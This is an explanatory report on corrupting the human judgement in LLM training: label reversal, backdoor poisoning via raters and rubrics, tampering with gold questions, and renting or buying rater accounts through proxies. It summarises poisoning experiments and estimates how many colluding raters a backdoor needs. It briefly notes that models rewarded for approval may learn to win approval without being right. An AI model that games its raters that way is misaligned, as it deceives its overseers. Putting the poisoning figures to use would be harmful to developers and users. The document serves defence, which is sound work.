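# Attacks on the people who label, review and oversee AI training, and how to defend against them

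## Where people's judgement enters AI training and how it can be attacked

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely partly on human judgement to train and test them. Paid workers write example answers, compare a model's answers, and try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. Employees and outside specialists examine the finished model and advise on whether to release it. Anyone who wants to change how the model behaves, or to steal what its developer knows, can therefore target these people instead of the developer's computers. An attacker can impersonate, bribe or threaten them, or steal their passwords. Even without an attacker, these people can make mistakes when a model's answer is false but convincing.

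The two jobs that matter most here are rater and safety reviewer. A rater is paid to judge or compare model answers. A safety reviewer examines a model, its logs or its test results, and can flag a problem or approve or block a release.

### From one click to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the model at this stage a "document generator". Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and most human judgement enters during this second phase.

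Suppose a rater sees the prompt "How should I store leftover rice?" and two answers. Answer A is to cool the rice quickly and refrigerate it, and answer B is to leave it on the stove overnight. The rater clicks A. The platform stores the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer in a record called a preference label.

The developer then uses many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out the usual method, which rests on a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is

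P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A already scores 2 points above B, the formula gives A an 88% chance, so a click on A changes the scores only slightly. A bad click on B, which had a 12% chance, pushes that pair's scores about seven times as hard as a click on A would, and in the wrong direction. Honest labels on similar answers counteract this, so a single bad click rarely matters, but several hundred coordinated ones on a narrow subject might.

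In the last step, the main model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the main model directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization.

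The rater never sees the answers that come out of this last step. The reward model extends the click about rice to food-safety prompts that no person has judged. Developers want this generalization because good preference data is expensive and slow to collect, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It also makes corrupting a label worthwhile for an attacker, because the effect can spread to prompts the rater never saw.

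### The other decisions people make

Comparing answers is the best-known human task in training, but several others carry as much weight or more.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Contractors, often specialists | The responses the model first learns to imitate |
| Preference labels | Raters | The reward model's scores |
| Rubrics and automatic tests | Specialists and engineers | The score of every attempt at a task |
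| Rating instructions and gold questions | Team leads | What raters look for, and which raters keep their jobs |
| Safety tests | Contractors, staff, outside experts | The evidence on how the model behaves |
| Release approval | A small group of staff | Whether the public gets the model |

A gold question is a task with a known right answer, which a manager mixes in unannounced to test a rater. Whoever sets the gold answers can influence which raters stay. If a gold answer is wrong, careful raters are marked down and those who agree with it are kept.

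Rubrics are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine, 2026), Josh Dzieza followed the people who write them. On one project, several hundred workers invented questions a user might ask, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the result.

A preference label settles one comparison, but a rubric can affect many scores because a machine applies it repeatedly. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They describe the standard arrangement, in which the model attempts a task and an automatic grader scores the attempt, either by running a test or by having a language model check it against a rubric. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least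 once in 64 or 128 tries, so one person's rubric may determine a hundred scores or more.

People also decide whether the finished model is safe. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in its September 2026 system card (the safety document it publishes with a new model) that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Outside workers therefore supply both training data and some of the safety evidence, and an attacker inside one vendor might reach both. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, and it also considers external evaluators' findings when deciding whether to launch. Some conclusions remain judgement calls even after extensive testing. For example, the company writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the new model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make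 chemical or biological weapons, so it applies the stricter protections as a precaution.

### How much still rests on people in 2026

No developer publishes the share of its training that depends on human judgement, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence.

Machines now do some of the work that human raters used to do. When a program can check a result, such as a sum or a piece of code, the model can learn from that check alone. Barber and Denain describe such training as central to how the leading developers now work. When no program can check the result, another language model can often compare the answers in the rater's place, following principles written by people, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a general move beyond human-annotated data towards AI-generated feedback. However, *What Do People Actually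 Want From AI?* finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though it notes how little they disclose.

Both substitutes still need people, to write the principles for one and the test for the other, and for much work the test is hard to write. Will Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk for engineers, starts from the difficulty that people can recognise an agent's work as good afterwards without being able to state a complete scoring rule beforehand. Dzieza traces the rubric boom to the same problem. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Code was the exception, because running it shows whether it works. Financial analysis has no such check, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create one by writing criteria.

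Spending also suggests that AI training still depends on human judgement. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, was paying them over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), citing The Information, reported that Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems. Mercor is only one firm, though, and some of its growth may be business taken from rivals.

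Most likely, people now produce a much smaller share of the individual scores a model learns from, and their remaining work has moved towards rubrics and tests that each govern many scores. The workforce still needs protection. The people who write rubrics deserve at least as much of it as the raters, who are still part of the process.

### Who does the work

Most raters are contractors who work for a vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing or Mercor, or for a vendor's subsidiary with a different name. The vendor sells the results to the developer. Pay varies widely. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives figures from 2023 and 2024 that go as low as $2 an hour in Kenya, compared with $10 to $25 in the United States for the same type of work. A survey of 160 American data workers, published in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found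 a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. At the top of the range, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour by October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid group as including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this work on top of a full-time job.

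These people are hard to protect partly because they often do not know whom they work for. Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". A worker who does not know the client's name cannot easily recognize a fake message from the client.

Legitimate recruitment can also look much like an attack. Dzieza's main subject, a writer he calls Katya, first took a Mercor job advertisement for a scam. The link led to a page that asked her to switch on her camera for an interview with an AI, and she closed it. When she later accepted an offer, the terms included a background check and monitoring software on her own computer. Her managers referred to the customer only as "the client". After that project disappeared without warning, another offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes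 after signing. Security training teaches people to distrust urgency, unknown senders and requests to install software, but all three were an ordinary part of getting this work.

Honest mistakes are also common in this work, so deliberate errors are easy to hide among them. In the American survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those working to a time estimate felt that it was often too short for accuracy. Vendors struggle to supervise even willing workers. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to know whether contractors were "actually verified" or were having a language model do the task.

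According to the same interviews, developers have been moving some of this work in-house to avoid paying the vendor's margin, to keep their training priorities confidential, and because their own staff are the experts in fields such as AI research. In-house staff are easier to vet and to equip with secure computers. There are also fewer of them, and each tends to have wider access.

### Four routes and two kinds of harm

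An attacker using a false identity either gets hired under it or takes over the work of someone already hired. For example, a vendor may believe it has hired a nurse in Ohio, when a stranger who invented her or rents her account is doing the rating.

An attacker who steals a login can use a genuine worker's account. Attackers usually steal logins through phishing, which means sending a message that poses as legitimate to get someone to reveal a login, click a link or take some other action.

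An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, whether by choice, for pay or under pressure. Identity checks and strong logins do little to stop a bribed or coerced insider, who uses their own name and account.

Model output can mislead an honest rater when it is wrong in a way the rater cannot see. An adversary may have tampered with the model, but ordinary training can produce the same result, because a model rewarded when raters approve its answers may learn to win approval without being right.

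These routes can lead to stolen information or corrupted judgement. Stolen information can include rubrics and prompts that reveal a developer's plans, answers from unreleased models, and workers' identity documents. Judgement is corrupted when labels, rubrics or safety findings no longer reflect what a competent and honest person would have decided. A false identity, a stolen login or an insider can cause either harm, while misleading output mainly corrupts judgement.

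Almost all the documented incidents involve theft or fraud, such as the March 2026 breach at Mercor, after which Meta suspended its work with the company. Deliberate corruption of labels may be rare, because theft and payroll fraud bring in money quickly while slanting a chatbot's answers benefits only a few unusual attackers. It may also go unnoticed, because a slanted label looks like a tired rater's mistake, whereas stolen files tend to surface. The public record can't distinguish between these explanations, so the scarcity of documented cases doesn't mean that corruption never happens.

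Estimates of corruption therefore have to come from elsewhere. Experiments on poisoning, which means deliberately putting wrong or slanted examples or labels into training data, help estimate how much damage it does. Phishing tests and insider cases from other industries help estimate how often it happens. Both kinds of evidence are imperfect guides. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and an employee with a pension has different reasons for loyalty from a contractor whose project could end at any time.

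### The example programme

Rates of this kind mean little without a headcount, so this section uses an invented labelling programme, called the example programme, about a thirtieth the size of Mercor's contractor pool. It has 1,000 raters and 40 team leads, each responsible for 25 raters. The team leads can change the rating instructions and the gold questions. Ten safety reviewers examine the trained model and can flag, block or approve it.

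The raters judge 200,000 comparisons, and each comparison gets one preference label from one rater. If they share the work equally, each rater supplies 200 labels, or 0.1% of the total. A team lead supplies no labels but sets the instructions for 5,000 of them, or 2.5%. The safety reviewers also supply no labels, but their decisions apply to the whole model.

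## How much one corrupted person can change

Published experiments suggest that one rater's 200 labels in the example programme are probably too few to change the finished model's general behaviour, but they might be enough to change it on a narrow subject. A team lead who edits the instructions that every rater follows could have as much effect as a couple of hundred raters. The experiments used fairly small models, so they are a better guide to which roles matter most than to exact thresholds.

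### What one reversed label does

To make people's choices as probable as possible, training reduces a penalty on each label, which comes straight from the pairwise formula:

penalty = −log P(chosen answer preferred) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

The penalty is larger when the scores gave the choice a lower probability. Suppose the current scores give answer A a probability P of beating answer B. An honest label for A then raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 1 − P, while a reversed label lowers it in proportion to P.

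| Current probability that A wins | Upward push from an honest label | Downward push from a reversed label | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

The total difference is always 1, because the attacker both removes the honest push and adds the wrong one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the equivalent result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a reward model. Their proof covers a simplified model that scores answers by adding up fixed features. Since every reversal adds a fixed push, they could calculate a minimum number of reversals for any change an attacker wants:

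reversals needed ≥ (G − ε) / 2β

G is the strength with which the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's target, ε is the remaining pull the attacker will tolerate, and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each label. The bound is low when the attacker's target is close to what honest raters already favour, and high when it is the opposite. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of, say, ten reversals can succeed. These guarantees don't directly apply to a full-size language model, where the effect of a reversal changes as training proceeds.

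Narrow subjects are more exposed, as a small example shows. Suppose the programme contains 100 nearly identical comparisons about storing rice, and the rater chose refrigeration in 88 of them. If the reward model learned from these alone, its scores for the two answers would end up 1.99 points apart, the gap at which the formula gives refrigeration an 88% chance of being preferred. Reversing one label makes the count 87 to 13 and narrows the gap to 1.90. Reversing 38 makes the count 50 to 50 and removes the preference, even though those labels are only 0.019% of the whole dataset. In practice, honest labels about other foods would offset some of this.

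A lone rater would struggle to do it, though. If the platform hands out comparisons at random, each rater has only about a one in ten chance of seeing even one of those hundred. To succeed, the rater needs some way to choose what to judge, such as picking tasks from a list or writing the prompts.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Most of the figures for preference labels still come from early experiments on models that are now outdated. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious rater who both writes prompts and judges the answers. They simulated this rater by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, then trained LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on it. In the altered comparisons, the prompt contained a secret word and the label favoured the more harmful answer. The aim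 was to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the secret word, or trigger.

Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to mislead the reward model. On test prompts with the trigger, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher 73% of the time before the attack and 42.5% of the time after it, which is worse than guessing. On prompts without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

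The finished model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to alter 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, before the backdoor appeared in it. They thought that rate might be impractical for a real attacker. Altering 3% was enough if all the altered prompts concerned one subject, but then the backdoor worked mainly on that subject. Altering 3% was also enough if the final stage of training went through the data twice.

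An attacker who cannot change the prompts has fewer options. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) only reversed labels, aiming to make a model give longer answers, which take more computation to produce. They reversed 5% of the labels in a public AI-safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 73% of answers were longer than those of a model trained on the unaltered labels.

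Much of that effect came from choosing the right labels. When Wang and colleagues instead picked at random among comparisons where the longer answer had lost, only 57% of answers came out longer. Random selection also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, which a developer might notice, while careful selection raised it only to 9.9%. However, careful selection requires seeing the entire dataset, which a database administrator at the vendor can do but a rater can't. Filtering didn't help much. Discarding the 5% of examples with the highest penalty still left 65% of answers longer, and it raised the harmful share to 12%.

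In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to plant opinions in language models. They picked six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and used a language model to write answers that praised or criticised them. They then added comparisons built from these answers to two public datasets. The added comparisons made up 1% of one dataset (3,500 comparisons) and 4.6% of the other (2,000). Their main model was FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters. Eighteen of 24 attempts met their criteria for success, which included the wanted opinion appearing in at least 10% of answers after three rounds of training.

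Praise spread more easily than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of answers praised the target, whatever the question was about. A developer would spot a chatbot that brings Coca-Cola into every reply, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. A competent attacker would want the praise to appear rarely and in the right places, and Baumgärtner and colleagues left that kind of attack to later work.

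### Whether the share or the number of bad labels matters

The example programme has almost five times as many labels as Rando and Tramèr's dataset. If an attacker needs 5% of the labels, they need 10,000, which takes 50 colluding raters. If they need about 2,100 labels regardless of the dataset's size, 11 raters would be enough.

Rando and Tramèr have some evidence that the share of altered data matters. Two passes through the data with 3% altered produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5% altered, even though the two passes included more altered examples in total. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that points the same way for one type of attack. If an attacker adds new comparisons without reversing existing ones, the number they need to add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

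Work since 2025 suggests that the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Adding 250 corrupted documents gave models of every size a backdoor that made them produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the text. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Adding 100 documents did not work. The number also mattered more than the share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

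Those experiments concern text that a model learns to imitate, so they apply more directly to contractors who write example answers than to raters. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack closer to rating, by an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote the answers up or down. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, and voted for that statement whenever it appeared. With 200 such votes among 2,000 pieces of feedback, an open 7-billion-parameter model picked a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the attack.

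The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It usually went back to the truth about the invented animal, and even 5,000 malicious votes in a dataset of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Computer code was a worrying exception. After 200 malicious votes, 60% of the model's freely written solutions contained the security flaw the attacker wanted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding what it knows. If so, a vendor should worry more about slanted ratings of code than about raters trying to teach a model false facts. Most of the experiments also used a training method designed for single votes. Under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim in about 11% of multiple-choice tests.

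The table converts these results into raters in the example programme, at 200 labels each and rounded up.

| Result | Labels altered | Raters needed if the share matters | Raters needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: trigger misleads the reward model | 0.5%, or 212 | 5 | 2 |
| Rando and Tramèr: backdoor in the finished model, one subject | 3%, or about 1,300 | 30 | 7 |
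| Rando and Tramèr: backdoor in the finished model, any subject | 5%, or about 2,100 | 50 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues: longer answers | 5%, or 16,500 | 50 | 83 |
| Hillel and colleagues: false headline chosen in multiple choice | 1%, or 100 | 10 | 1 |

Some attacks have worked with even smaller shares of corrupted data. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work that planted a backdoor through DPO by corrupting 0.5% of the preference data, and other work that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of labels. In the example programme, these shares correspond to five raters and three raters. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that an attacker can often produce the same reward model with a smaller set of reversed labels. Like RankPoison, the method of Wang and colleagues, this approach suits an attacker who can see and edit the stored data.

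The two views may be partly compatible. Honest labels counteract a bad label when they concern the same thing. Honest raters never use a secret trigger, so their labels do little against it, and the number of bad labels should matter most. A familiar subject such as food safety may already have thousands of honest labels, so the attacker's share of the labels on that subject should matter most. Hillel and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Rando and Tramèr's comparison of one pass with two doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because their attack used a trigger. A cautious planner should therefore assume that about ten colluding raters could plant a backdoor, and treat 50 as the optimistic figure.

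One person can act as ten or even fifty raters by renting or inventing accounts, and so control all the labels those accounts submit.

### Corrupting two stages at once

An attacker who can also corrupt the written examples used in another stage of training needs to corrupt fewer preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with a trigger meant to make the model obey harmful requests. They first corrupted 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) of the model refusing such requests. Immediately after this stage of training, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Honest preference training then brought the success rate close to zero, and a developer testing the model at that point would have concluded that the problem was gone.

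The backdoor was dormant, however. On the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the team compared different ways of splitting the corruption under DPO:

| Refusal examples corrupted | Preference labels corrupted | Triggered requests that the model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

In the third row, 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 22 examples, which one contractor could write in a few days. Corrupted labels alone reached 100% at a share of 2%, which would take about 20 raters in the example programme. That contractor and ten raters could match this result.

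When training used a reward model, corrupting only the examples or only the labels failed, but corrupting both succeeded on the larger models. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. Corrupted examples teach the model to write the harmful answer, and corrupted labels then cause the reward model to score it highly. Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly estimated that an attacker who reached only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean model already mentioned the target, in the tone the attacker wanted, in more than about 5% of its answers.

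This makes Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure harder to interpret, because in their experiments the corrupted data also went into the stage where the model learns from examples. They write that the attack works even when the data for that stage is clean, but in Sanderson and colleagues' tests, corrupting 5% of the preference labels alone had almost no effect. If the newer result is the better guide, raters who can only reach the reward model's labels are less dangerous than the earlier work suggested, and a vendor that supplies both examples and labels is more dangerous.

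Later stages of training tend to override earlier ones. When two attackers planted different triggers at different stages and a prompt contained both, the later attacker's behaviour dominated. In a three-stage test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO on clean data largely suppressed a backdoor planted in the written examples, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived the next stage. Other things being equal, people who supply data for the last stages need more protection than people who supply it early.

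Sanderson and colleagues note that when a fixed rule scores the answers, there are no preference labels to corrupt, and whoever writes the rule has the power that labelers would otherwise have.

### How well the results transfer to commercial training

The experiments make an attack look easier than it would be against a careful developer. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels, that one person judges each comparison, and that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts in the final stage of training. If three raters judged each comparison and the majority decided, the other two would usually outvote a single corrupted rater. Developers can also change the training itself. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels. Honest raters often contradict each other, and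 Rando and Tramèr suspect that a training method that works despite so much noise also resists a modest amount of sabotage.

Most of the researchers used fixed public datasets, which makes an attack look harder than it might be in practice, because their attackers could not try something, see how the model changed and adjust. A real rater on a long project might be able to do this, since developers often collect labels in rounds from successive versions of a model.

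Being larger does not seem to protect a model. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues found none across a twentyfold range of sizes. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests with a reward model, only the smallest model resisted. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading commercial model trained with its developer's own data and checks. In the closest test, Souly and colleagues repeated some of their work on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service.

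### How much further a team lead can reach

A team lead can change what raters think the right answer is. Suppose 5% of the example programme's comparisons, or 10,000, concern medical advice, and the platform assigns them at random, so each rater sees about ten. If a team lead edits the shared instructions to favour confident answers over cautious ones, and this changes the verdict on a quarter of the medical comparisons, 2,500 labels change. To change as many labels themselves, 250 raters would have to reverse their verdict on every medical comparison they saw.

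The assumption of a quarter comes from *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which tested edits to the rubrics that language models follow when they judge answers. The researchers kept only edits that looked natural and did not lower the judge's accuracy on a standard test. On a different set of questions, where nobody would normally check, the worst edits cut the judge's agreement with trusted labels by 27.9% for harmlessness and 9.5% for helpfulness. When the researchers trained models on the resulting labels, the models picked up the same bias. Even at the lower figure, the team lead's edit would have as much effect as about 95 raters.

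Ding and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the rubrics. They did not instruct it to slant them, but gave it a list of supposed mistakes to correct, some of which were really correct judgements. In a human workforce, a corrupted team lead could similarly pass falsified examples of "rater errors" to an honest colleague who writes the guidelines, and the colleague would slant them unknowingly.

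The comparison has limits because Ding and colleagues tested AI judges, which apply a rubric more literally than people do. Human raters forget instructions, skim them, or complain about ones that seem wrong, and a complaint could expose the attack. But a contractor who fears losing the project has good reason to follow a strange instruction without comment.

A corrupted team lead can also slant the labels more slowly, by tampering with the gold questions used to test raters. Suppose a test has 100 gold questions, the pass mark is 90, and the team lead has entered wrong answers for five of them. A careful rater who answers those five correctly and gets 92% of the other 95 right scores about 87 and fails. A rater with the same skill who shares the team lead's slant scores about 92 and passes. Over several rounds the careful raters leave, and those who remain give slanted labels that they sincerely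 believe are right. No published experiment has measured how quickly this would happen.

The damage from either method depends on how many raters receive the team lead's edits. If an edit reaches only the team lead's own 25 raters, they see about 250 medical comparisons. A quarter of those is about 62 labels, equal to the effect of roughly six corrupted raters. Sharing one set of instructions across all 40 teams multiplies the effect by 40. Most programmes have good reason to share instructions, since raters who follow different rules produce inconsistent labels.

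*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that correcting the instructions doesn't repair a model already trained on the labels.

### Ranking the roles

Safety reviewers are hard to place on the same scale because they add nothing to the model. A corrupted reviewer can only let through a fault that already exists, whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident. Corrupting one of ten reviewers achieves little if they all see the same evidence and any of them can block a release. But if each reviewer covers a separate area, a corrupted one can hide any fault in their area.

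The ranking below includes the people who maintain the stored data and the people who write example answers, although the example programme's headcount leaves them out. The ranking assumes one label per comparison and no second check on edits. The order of the middle rows is a judgement, because no experiment has compared these roles directly.

| Rank | Role | What one person can reach | Main limit |
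|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who can edit the stored data | All 200,000 labels, with a free choice of which to reverse | Access logs and backup copies |
| 2 | Team lead or specialist who edits shared instructions, rubrics or gold answers | Every label on the chosen subject | The edit has to look reasonable to raters |
| 3 | Safety reviewer | The release decision, or one area of testing | Cannot add a fault; ranks first if one signature is enough for release |
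| 4 | Writer of example answers | Dozens to hundreds of texts, possibly enough for a backdoor | Honest training afterwards can suppress it |
| 5 | Team lead whose edits stay within the team | 5,000 labels, or 2.5% | Other teams' labels counteract the slant |
| 6 | Rater who writes prompts or chooses tasks | 200 labels, all on one subject or with one trigger | Probably needs several accomplices |
| 7 | Rater who judges randomly assigned comparisons | 200 scattered labels, or 0.1% | Honest labels outweigh them on almost every subject |

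## Checking who is really doing the work

Ranking an ordinary rater last assumes that a different person uses each account. Reporters have found people openly trading rater accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp, and an identity check at sign-up does little to stop someone from handing over a genuine account later. Most of the traders seem to want wages, but someone who wanted to slant a model could use the same accounts.

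### How an account opens and changes hands

Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs for rating and writing tasks, is the best-documented example. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes Outlier's sign-up process. Applicants submit a name, address and phone number, and confirm the number through a link. They then provide identity and tax documents and connect a payment account, usually PayPal. Once Outlier has verified all this, the account is "ready to task".

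According to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company and its identity-verification contractor, Persona, may also collect selfies and pictures of a government ID and use them to measure the applicant's face, at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024) ties each account on generative AI projects to one country, and Outlier may pause the account if the rater tries to work from anywhere else.

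Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid sharing, buying or selling accounts, but Outlier sets pay by country, so a rater in Nairobi can earn much more through a Canadian account than through a Kenyan one. Some people buy an account. Others rent one from an owner who passes the identity checks, then do the work themselves and split the pay with the owner. Relatives sometimes share an account.

The buyer or renter still has to appear to be in the right country. A VPN, which routes internet traffic through another location, often fails because platforms recognise the IP addresses that commercial VPN companies use. The people AlgorithmWatch spoke to instead used residential proxies, which route traffic through a home connection, so a worker in Kenya appears to be in Spain.

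### What the undercover tests found

AlgorithmWatch's reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number and ID. "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix started the application through a Spanish proxy, and Outlier sent a confirmation message to the reporters' phone. The reporters stopped when the next step required a photo ID. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work.

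Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called "Rehan" offered one for $70, including a proxy. After receiving the money, he asked for another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid $100 and never got an account.

For the last test they posed as "Tudor", an account owner looking for someone to do his work for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with him. "Victor" showed Tudor a Canadian account he had worked on the week before, and said its owner gave him half the pay. "Jonathan" sent images of an Italian account, including the address of the proxy he used. "Mugo" said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he didn't know.

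These tests don't show that $70 buys a working account, since the only seller who was paid was a swindler. Felix may have been boasting. The evidence that people rent accounts is better, because Victor and Jonathan could show accounts they said they had used. If Mugo was telling the truth, one person can control 40 accounts, but Outlier can also find them. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning far more people. Outlier did not directly answer whether it could be certain who was doing the work, but said it verifies every contributor's identity and uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud.

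The trade extends well beyond the groups AlgorithmWatch joined. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real and fake training accounts, and found similar offers on WhatsApp and Telegram. About 40 of the Facebook groups were taken down for policy violations. The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of working accounts, because a single group can have a thousand members and many of the sellers may be like Rehan.

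An attacker could probably afford the accounts. Ten colluding raters might be enough to plant a backdoor, and ten accounts would cost $1,500 at Rehan's total asking price of $150 each. Getting them onto the right project would be harder. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to the privacy group noyb. If it picked the example programme's 1,000 raters from them at random, an attacker would need about 9,000 accounts to expect ten places. But real projects recruit by language and subject, and Mugo described his accounts as maths, physics and chemistry accounts. If only 5,000 people qualified for the project, 50 accounts would be enough.

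### The Bulba programme

Scale AI has had trouble keeping unqualified people out of its work for Google. Its Bulba Experts programme was supposed to provide training data from specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors filled it with what internal documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot. Inc. magazine reported this in 2025 from those documents and interviews with former contractors, as Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

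A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody ran background checks, even when the client wanted people with particular degrees. The manager also said that another department once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some that Scale AI removed came back through a VPN. Memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Blocking whole countries shuts out honest workers and probably increases demand for borrowed accounts.

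Scale AI disputes the story. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes the company's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, who called it full of inaccuracies and said that safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Both versions could be partly true, because documents about spam show that somebody was finding it. Neither side has said how much spam went undetected, which is the important figure. Inc. only raised the question of whether bad data had reached Google.

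### Raters who let a chatbot answer

A rater who passes every identity check can still hand the work to a chatbot. In Brazil, people working for the vendor Appen on a Meta project used ChatGPT to classify material because of time pressure and poor guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups in which workers exchange advice on getting AI models to do their tasks. The Bulba supervisors received so much machine-written text that someone advised them to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect such text.

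None of these accounts gives a rate, so they don't show how common the practice is. It is also hard to measure, because a detector such as ZeroGPT needs text to examine, and a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves no text. One option is to look at comparisons on which careful people split about evenly. A rater who agrees with the same chatbot on nearly all of them probably isn't making the choices alone.

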